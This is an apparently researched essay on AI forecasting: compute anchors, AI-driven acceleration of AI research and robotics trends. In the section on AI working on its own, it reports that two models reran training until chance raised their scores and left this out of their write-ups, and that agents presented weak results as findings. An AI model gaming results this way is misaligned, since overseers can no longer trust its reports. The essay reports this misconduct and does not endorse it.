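A person learns for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, before mastering a difficult profession. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, which 1,000 H100s could do in 12 days. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders prefer a higher rate, which gives 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP. They also give a figure of nearly 10³⁵, based on an estimate by the chipmaker Cerebras.

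Developers would probably fail many times before succeeding. The blog Bayesian Investor guessed in 2017 that each attempt to raise an AI to the level of a five-year-old would take as much computing as a brain does in one to three years, and that success would take tens to thousands of attempts. Even a thousand attempts of three years each add up to only 100 lifetimes of learning. The bigger uncertainty is whether an AI can learn from as little experience as a child does.

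### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as "biological anchors", used these ideas to estimate a probability of transformative AI for each year. Holden Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. That definition concerns AI's effects, so it does not match AGI exactly. Cotra treats computing as the key bottleneck and asks when someone could afford the necessary training run, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

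Cotra first assumes that the finished model runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times a central estimate for the brain. The next step is to estimate the training compute it would need with the methods of 2020, and here the anchors differ:

- The lifetime anchor assumes that AI learns as efficiently as a person.
- The neural network anchors use scaling laws to estimate how many examples a model of this size needs. They multiply that by the horizon, the time the model must act before it finds out how well it did. A related anchor sets the number of weights by the information in the human genome.
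- The evolution anchor adds up the computing done by all animals' nervous systems over about a billion years, in case developers have to repeat evolution's search.

For the neural network anchors, training compute is

10¹⁶ FLOP/s × number of examples × horizon in seconds

The three middle rows below illustrate this with 10¹⁴ examples.

| Anchor | Training compute |
| --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP |
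| Neural network, one-second horizon | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Neural network, one-day horizon | 10³⁵ FLOP |
| Neural network, one-year horizon | 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Cotra gives each anchor a spread of values and a weight. She puts most of the weight on the neural network anchors and 10% on the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

The requirement falls as algorithms improve, and the affordable budget rises. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists Cotra's assumptions. The computing that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending on one training run rises from about $1 million to as much as 1% of the largest economy's yearly output, or about $200 billion in 2020. Each trend eventually levels off. Ignoring that, the effective budget grows between 2020 and 2050 by about

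4,096 × 4,096 × 200,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹²

In 2020, $1 million bought roughly 10²³ FLOP, so the effective budget in 2050 would be about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of the anchors. Cotra's full calculation therefore gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s and about 80% by 2100.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, partly because long horizons had come to seem less necessary and partly because AI that could automate AI research might be transformative without first mastering everything else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates of compute-based models for AGI, defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work, are now in the 2030s. It adds the caution that nobody has independently validated the influential models.

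Cotra's assumption about algorithms turned out to be the most cautious. Cotra assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every 2.5 years, which implies a fivefold gain in efficiency from 2020 to 2026. The usual estimate of 3x a year implies a gain of about 700-fold. The price of computing fell only slightly faster than Cotra assumed.

### Objections to using the brain as a guide

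In 2021 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use operations so differently that we can learn little from counting the brain's operations about how much computing power another design needs. Brains evolved with slow cells and a limited energy supply, while chip designers work under different limits. The computing power needed also depends on what developers know, so it can fall suddenly when someone finds a better method.

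Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms, but argues in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method can still limit the range of plausible dates. If developers will soon be able to afford even a wasteful way of producing intelligence, a forecast that AGI is centuries away needs some other justification.

But the upper bound is not firm. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computing power than storing text or running a simple video game. Developers could save some computing power by selecting directly for intelligence, whereas evolution also had to select for things like resistance to disease. Nobody knows whether this would save more than simulating the world would add.

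The result also depends heavily on which anchor a forecaster trusts, because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. As Kurzweil argued, errors of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by only a few years, provided computing grows quickly. At 5x a year, a requirement 1,000 times as large delays AGI by a little over four years, but at 1.56x a year, the middle path after 2030, the delay is more than 15 years. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the 100,000-fold gap between the two estimates of the brain's computing power shifts the date by 34 years.

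Besides sufficient hardware, AGI also needs a method for using it. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers already thought were limited by computing. Many researchers had chosen fields they thought were limited by knowledge, where faster computers would not necessarily help.

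Moravec replied that human intuition rests on a great deal of unconscious computing as well as terabytes of knowledge. Language models mostly support this, because training on text gives them knowledge that no programmer had to write down. Carlsmith points out more generally that training turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write. But developers still had to invent the Transformer, and we can't learn from a hardware forecast whether AGI needs another invention like it or when that would come.

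### What today's systems suggest

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals 20 human lifetimes of learning if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes. The largest run possible in 2026, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, equals 4,000 lifetimes, yet no AI is as good as experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So either the brain does much more computing than Carlsmith estimates, or current methods learn much less efficiently than people.

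Poor learning efficiency is part of the explanation. At six tokens a second, a person would need more than 7,000 years to read the text that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. A more efficient training method might bring the computing needed closer to the lifetime anchor, but developers have not found one.

Running a model is cheap by comparison. One that uses 200 billion weights for each token and writes 100 tokens a second performs

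2 × 200 billion × 100 = 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

which is a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate. Developers keep the size of their best models secret, but even one 100 times as large would need only 4 × 10¹⁵. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could still be right if the abilities that AI lacks are the expensive ones. Those abilities would then have to raise the cost of running a model at least 25,000-fold, which seems unlikely given how much skilled work AI can already do.

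Models learn mostly from feedback on single tokens, yet the best can complete some tasks that take people a week. So training for long tasks doesn't always require equally long feedback, which is evidence against Cotra's one-year horizon. But AI is weakest where good results are hard to recognize or slow to appear, so the one-second horizon may be too short for AGI. The best guess seems to be a requirement between those two rows.

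If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, the largest training run possible in 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, more than the figure in the one-second row. The next table shows the same conversion for 2041, assuming that algorithms improve 3x a year until 2030 and then at the slower rates calculated earlier for each path. The last column caps the total gain since 2020 at 100,000-fold, the most that Cotra allowed for.

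| Path | Largest run in 2041 | In 2020 terms | In 2020 terms, with Cotra's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending levels off | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10³⁵ | 8 × 10³⁴ |
| Factories keep expanding | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| AI enlarges the economy | 2 × 10³³ FLOP | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Even the slowest path passes or comes close to the one-day horizon. The middle path passes the one-year horizon only if algorithms improve more than Cotra thought possible. None of the three paths reaches the evolution anchor. These comparisons assume that efficiency gains measured mostly on text prediction also apply to the abilities AI still lacks.

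## Can AI research done by AI keep the trends going?

AI already does much of the engineering in AI research, and METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Slower growth in computing would slow progress in algorithms after 2030, but more research by AI could offset much of that slowdown. It's much less certain that progress could keep speeding up without new hardware. That depends on how fast algorithms have really been improving and how much computing it takes to test ideas. In 2026, AI still did badly at carrying out whole research projects alone.

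### Three feedback loops

If AI can do AI research, better AI produces more research, which leads to even better AI. This feedback can run through software, chip design, or the building of factories and power plants, and the delays differ greatly between them.

Software improves fastest. New low-level code can go into use the day it is ready, and a better training method improves the next model, usually within months. A new chip takes about two years to develop, which allows about seven rounds of improvement before 2041. AI could also design factory equipment or plan building work, but a chip factory takes four to five years to build, which allows three rounds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a burst of new technology would speed up construction too, leading to an "industrial explosion".

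AI has already produced measurable savings in chips and code. Google uses AlphaChip, a reinforcement learning system, to arrange blocks of circuits on its TPU chips. Google reported that AlphaChip made the wires on its 2024 chip about 6% shorter than its engineers' layouts did, though outside researchers dispute whether the method beats older software. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs and an automatic test to pick the best ones. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one piece of low-level code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. In January 2026, TTT-Discover produced code for one step of the protein model AlphaFold that beat the best human-written version by more than 15%.

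These savings are small compared with the trends. If computing capacity grows 2.5x a year, it rises by 0.7% every three days.

AI could contribute more by taking over the thinking in chip research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research, because labor makes up about 70% of research spending. With ten times the thinking and the same laboratories, research input would rise by

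10^0.7 ≈ 5 times

Under the earlier model of chip research, the industry would need only 2.7 times as many researchers by 2041 to keep up its old pace. But that model leaves out physical limits, and AI can't do much to shorten the months a test chip spends in the factory.

### When software progress speeds up by itself

The earlier equation for algorithmic progress counted only computing for experiments, E. A version that also includes research labor, L, is

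(dA/dt) / A ∝ (L^0.55 · E^0.45)^λ / A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency. The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 come from a model by Ryan Greenblatt.

Suppose that AI does all the research labor and hardware stays fixed. Then E is constant. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(0.55·λ − β), which rises over time if

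0.55 · λ/β > 1

More AI researchers then outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the left side is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

Past growth gives a rough value for λ/β. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x a year and experimental computing perhaps 4x, so the combined research input has grown by

1.6^0.55 × 4^0.45 ≈ 2.4x a year

If algorithms improved 3x a year in response, λ/β is log 3 / log 2.4, or about 1.25. If they improved 10x a year, λ/β is about 2.6. The table shows what would follow in each case, assuming λ is 1 and progress starts at its past rate.

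| | Algorithms have improved 3x a year | Algorithms have improved 10x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 · λ/β | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| First doubling of efficiency | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 37 months | 1.3 months |
| Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) | 16 years | 23 months |

Both rates are within the range of published estimates, yet one leads to a long slowdown and the other to an explosion. In the second case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 33 months, which is impossible, so progress would have to run into some other limit first.

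The feedback would probably be weaker on fixed hardware than past gains suggest, because many of those gains appeared only as computers grew. Forethought estimates gains of about 1.9x a year for a fixed amount of training compute, which lowers 0.55 · λ/β to 0.4.

But better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If each doubling of A made AI's research labor 2.8 times as useful instead of twice as useful, progress would accelerate even in the 3x case.

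All of this assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI would make research only ten times as fast.

### Feedback while hardware keeps growing

Hardware won't stand still, and this changes the answer a great deal. If computing keeps growing, it adds both experiments and AI researchers. In the long run, algorithms then improve at

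(λ/β) / (1 − 0.55 · λ/β)

times the growth rate of computing, on a logarithmic scale. For the 3x case this is about 4.

On the middle path after 2030, where computing grows 1.56x a year, algorithms would improve almost 6x a year. Even if spending leveled off and computing grew only 1.3x a year, algorithms would improve about 2.8x a year, close to the cautious estimate of today's rate. Without AI researchers, algorithms would improve only 1.4x a year on the first path and 1.2x on the second.

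So AI research done by AI could keep algorithms improving at their present rate even if the feedback is too weak to cause an explosion. But the result is sensitive to λ/β. If past progress was at the lower rate of 1.9x a year, algorithms on the middle path would improve only 1.7x a year. AI would also have to take over essentially all research labor first.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that the software loop has started comes from inside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied internal records there and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

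The only part of the evidence outsiders can see is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

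Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz notes that without the unreleased models, the results could fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the speed-up, because compute had not been growing any faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

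Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even someone who saw all of it might therefore reach a different conclusion from METR's.

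Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

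### What doubled progress requires of researchers

To double the pace of overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 15², or 225x a year. Training compute still grows only 5x, so algorithms must improve 45x a year instead of 3x, which is about 3.5 times as fast on the same scale.

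In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses slightly different assumptions and puts this factor at 2 to 3. If labor and experiments matter equally, and experimental computing grows no faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labor is needed. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each of them had ten days to work in every day.

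In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but such polls have a poor record. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. When staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos, Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. AI may write longer code than a person would, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

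However, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Even the lower estimate of 1.4, based on all developers' models, exceeds that range. By the same arithmetic, a speedup of 1.4 would require algorithms to improve twice as fast and labor to rise about fourfold.

Accounting for extra computing could lower these figures. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from computing for experiments. With Greenblatt's weights, if labor and experimental computing rose by the same factor, computing would account for 45% of the effect. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

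AI may be why Anthropic bought or reassigned the extra computing, but this objection still matters for the software loop, which has to work on fixed hardware.

### AI working on its own

OpenAI's researchers also rely increasingly on coding agents. By the company's own data, these agents finish almost half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. In these examples AI is assisting people, but a self-sustaining loop would also need AI to choose what to try and recognize when it has worked.

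*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a recent technique that humans had invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

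Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When scores are compared after similar training times, the figure falls to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, although their own notes show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out. An AI researcher saves people much less time if they have to check its work this closely.

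Newer models had probably seen the human method during training, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after some bad results. Neither matched the original method. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI on less well-defined problems. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and extra money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

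The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The authors clearly rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

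The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the flaws were basic enough that this probably didn't decide the outcome. A bigger weakness is that the two studies together cover only three research questions. The models are also older than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October.

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

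These results are compatible with METR's. If people choose the ideas and AI implements them in an hour instead of two days, research can speed up a lot without AI having any judgment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR similarly concluded that Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff had seen "signs of life". But faster implementation can only speed up research so much, because human judgment becomes the bottleneck as everything else gets faster. How far the loop can go therefore depends on whether AI's judgment improves as quickly as its engineering has.

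### Would scarce computing stop the loop?

Even AI systems with excellent research judgment would need computers to test their ideas. How much this would limit them is disputed, and depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at either 2.6 or about zero, depending on how they counted computing.

A standard formula shows how much depends on the value. If both inputs matter equally at the start,

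research input = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose that experimental computing is fixed and labor becomes unlimited:

| Elasticity, σ | Most that research input can rise |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.8 | 16x |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the loop must eventually fade unless computing grows. But if σ is 0.8, research could still become up to 16 times as fast before the loop fades, and algorithmic progress that would have taken ten or twenty years at the old pace might take only one or two. Economists rarely measure σ precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

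Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that computing is a weaker bottleneck than such estimates suggest. The estimates mostly come from ordinary industries, where companies made small changes to their mix of workers and machines, so they are weak evidence of what a huge number of automated researchers could do. Those researchers could choose experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. Algorithmic progress also does not seem to have slowed as frontier models grew, even though companies could run fewer experiments at full size.

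That last argument is the strongest reply to an elasticity of zero, but it isn't decisive, because the total computing used for experiments was growing quickly throughout. The researcher Ege Erdil has long argued that algorithmic progress depends on this growth, and that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be limited by how many experiments they could run.

METR's findings count against the most extreme version of the bottleneck. If labor could not replace computing at all, making Anthropic's researchers more productive would have added nothing. An elasticity of 0.5 would also be hard to reconcile with labor alone speeding up algorithms 3.5-fold, since labor alone could then at most double the pace. However, if Tadepalli is right that experimental computing grew along with productivity, a much lower elasticity could be consistent with the same speed-up.

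### Predictions for the next two years

People who expect the loop to strengthen predict dramatic changes by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and AI research is close to full automation by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

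Erdil thinks such an outcome is possible but unlikely. In a debate that podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert. Owen and Bye also think AI is far from automating AI research, though they stress how quickly it is improving.

The pace of progress in 2027 should help show who is right. Each further improvement takes more work, so if AI's contribution stops growing, the pace will drift back toward the old rate. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, AI must be getting steadily more useful to researchers. If it rises to three or four times the old rate without much more computing for experiments, the case for a serious bottleneck will be very weak.

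People outside the companies can tell these outcomes apart only if the companies publish enough information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting the share of research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing. Figures for the computing used in experiments would be especially useful, because they could show how much of the speed-up comes from AI and how much from more chips.

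## What do the trends mean for robots?

Robots benefit from the same improvements in AI as software, but probably more slowly. They have to react in a fraction of a second on limited power, and their training data comes partly from the physical world. In 2026 general-purpose language models became surprisingly good at controlling robot arms, which suggests that better AI software will also make robots more capable. But most commercially useful robots still do simple jobs in settings arranged around them, and even with excellent software, new robots would need years of testing and manufacturing.

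### Why movement is hard for machines

Moravec, whose hardware forecast turned out roughly right, observed in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this gap to evolution, since animals have needed to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Movement feels easy to people because they don't notice how much work their brains do to control it.

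Some movements are harder for robots than others. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Robots already deliver food and inspect underwater pipelines for paying customers. But in February 2026, no robot could assemble a simple piece of IKEA furniture, and no general-purpose robot had cooked pasta.

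### From camera image to motor command

Most current robot models build on models that learned from text, images or video. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google researchers made an early one, RT-2, in 2023. They took a language model that could read images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result was a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which works in a loop:

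1. The robot's cameras supply an image, and the user supplies an instruction.
2. The model processes both together and outputs numbers that give the gripper's next position and rotation.
3. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there, and the motors move the joints.
4. The cameras take a new image, and the loop starts again.

The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights. It ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second, too few for many tasks.

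Some newer models output a short sequence of movements at once, and the robot carries it out while the model computes the next one. Others combine a large, slow model with a small, fast one. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, a model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and another with 80 million sends commands 200 times a second. Developers train these models in data centers, but a finished model can run there or on the robot.

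### What fits on an onboard computer

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, released in 2025, is a computer for robots. It has 128 GB of memory, which it reads at 273 GB a second, and does roughly 500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It draws up to 130 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, which reads its memory twelve times as fast.

Suppose that a model with 8-bit weights processes 1,000 tokens of images and instructions for each decision, and that the computer reaches 40% of its peak speed. Each token takes about two operations per weight. At ten decisions a second, the largest model that fits is

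- Memory: 273 GB ÷ 10 = 27 GB, or 27 billion weights
- Arithmetic: 500 trillion × 40% ÷ 10 ÷ 2,000 = 10 billion weights

The smaller number is the limit. It is close to the size of Helix.

| Decisions per second | Most weights, by memory | Most weights, by arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 128 billion | 50 billion |
| 10 | 27 billion | 10 billion |
| 50 | 5.5 billion | 2 billion |

HumanoidMegaHub, a trade website, reports that Amazon is running a robot model with 62 billion weights on 500 robots. On this computer, a model of that size could make fewer than two decisions a second.

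If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, a 130-watt computer in 2041 will do about 47 times as much arithmetic, enough for a model with almost 500 billion weights to make ten decisions a second. Memory bandwidth would then be the tighter limit. If bandwidth per dollar keeps growing 7.8% a year, as it has on Nvidia's data center chips, it will triple by 2041, which would allow about 80 billion weights at the same price. Better algorithms could matter more, because they let a small model do what used to take a large one.

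Power is also scarce. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots last only about two hours on a charge. In that time, a 130-watt computer would use about a quarter of a 1 kWh battery. If the energy batteries store per kilogram grows 5% a year, roughly its long-run rate, it will about double by 2041.

A robot can avoid these limits by sending its camera images to a data center. It would still need a small local model in case the connection fails, as a researcher told Williams.

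### Language models as robot controllers

Until recently, general-purpose models were poor at controlling robots directly. Anthropic found in 2026 that its models finished at most 5.5% of manipulation tasks when they directed a robot arm's movements themselves. They did better when they could use a specialized robot model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was much better at controlling simulated robots than the older GPT-5.5. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on 42 simulated tasks, 50 times each, without training it further. At each turn, Astra saw three camera images and chose where the robot's two hands should go, and ordinary software planned the path. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.5 under the same conditions and 19.3% for the best of the 40 specialized models on the benchmark's public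 ranking.

Astra did best where the robot had to understand what to do. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialized model reached 5%. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best specialized model did in 59% of attempts. Across all precision tasks, Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts. It also had a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialized models did not. The team stopped testing on real robots after Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment.

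Later results on real robots were better. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

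Speed improved less, with the average delay before each set of movements falling from 15 seconds to 10.1. The arm can't adjust its grip during the delay. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when someone tried to have GPT-6 Astra control a walking robot with 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

*VICTR* (2026) suggests distilling frontier models into small ones that run on the robot. If the computing needed for a given skill falls 3x a year and the delay falls with it, going from ten seconds to a tenth of a second will take

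log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

provided that the skill survives in a much smaller model. So slowness looks like a temporary obstacle. Precision may be harder to fix, because specialized models trained on robot data are not reliable at it either.

### Does more data make robots more skilled?

Robot models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing, at least by some measures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the company Generalist AI trained models on over 270,000 hours of real manipulation, and that their prediction error fell along a power law as the data grew, though small models stopped improving. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with up to 2 billion weights and used it to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion.

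However, *Physical AI* warns that error on recorded data is a weak guide to success. When a robot makes a mistake, it changes the situation it faces next. Direct measurements of success are therefore more useful. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three kinds of robot.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested a cheaper source of data, first-person video of people doing things with their hands. The developers trained models on the video, then trained them for the robot tasks and tested them in simulation.

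| Hours of human video | Success in unfamiliar scenes | Success with randomized conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In familiar scenes, the robot's success rate stayed between 87% and 89% as the amount of video grew from 100 hours to 50,000. More video helped the robot cope with new surroundings but did little to reduce its remaining mistakes in familiar ones.

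The amount of extra data a reliable robot would need depends on how its success rate rises with data. The last tenfold increase in video raised the success rate in unfamiliar scenes by 10.8 percentage points. If each further tenfold increase does the same, reaching 99% will take about 12 million hours of video, or a year's work for 6,000 people wearing cameras. A large company could afford that. But the gains can't stay constant indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found on three other tasks that the failure rate falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data cuts failures by the same proportion. The last tenfold increase in video cut failures by 29%. At that rate, reducing the failure rate from 26.8% to 1% would take almost ten more tenfold increases, which is impossible.

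The same study found that data needs climb steeply with precision:

log N = a + k / (P − c)

where N is the number of demonstrations, P is the error the task allows, and a, k and c are constants fitted to each task. As P approaches c, the data needed grows without limit. For example, if an allowance 2 mm above c takes ten times as much data as a very loose task, 1 mm takes 100 times as much and 0.5 mm takes 10,000 times. More data of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to make robots precise by itself. They may also need better sensors, or the ability to notice a mistake and try again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that letting Astra take more steps greatly improved its results on some tasks, because it could recognize failed actions and correct them.

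### Where more data could come from

The most direct source is remote operation, in which a person steers the robot while the system records every movement. At 2,000 hours a year, 270,000 hours is 135 person-years of work, which is affordable, but a thousand times as much would not be. Variety also matters. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that in large experiments, adding new objects and surroundings often helped more than adding examples of the same conditions.

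Thousands of simulated robots can practice at once without breaking anything. This works well for walking and navigation, but simulators are worse at modeling friction and soft objects, which matter most for hands. AI may make simulators easier to build. 虎嗅网 describes a researcher who had GPT-6 Astra use recordings from a real robot to reconstruct the scene, including its physical properties, in a simulator.

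Robots at work could eventually supply far more data. If 50,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record a million hours daily, almost four times Generalist AI's whole collection. Much of that data would be repetitive, and companies have to sell useful robots before they can collect it. Still, the prospect of this data is a reason to expect faster progress once robots are good enough for ordinary jobs.

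### The argument from touch

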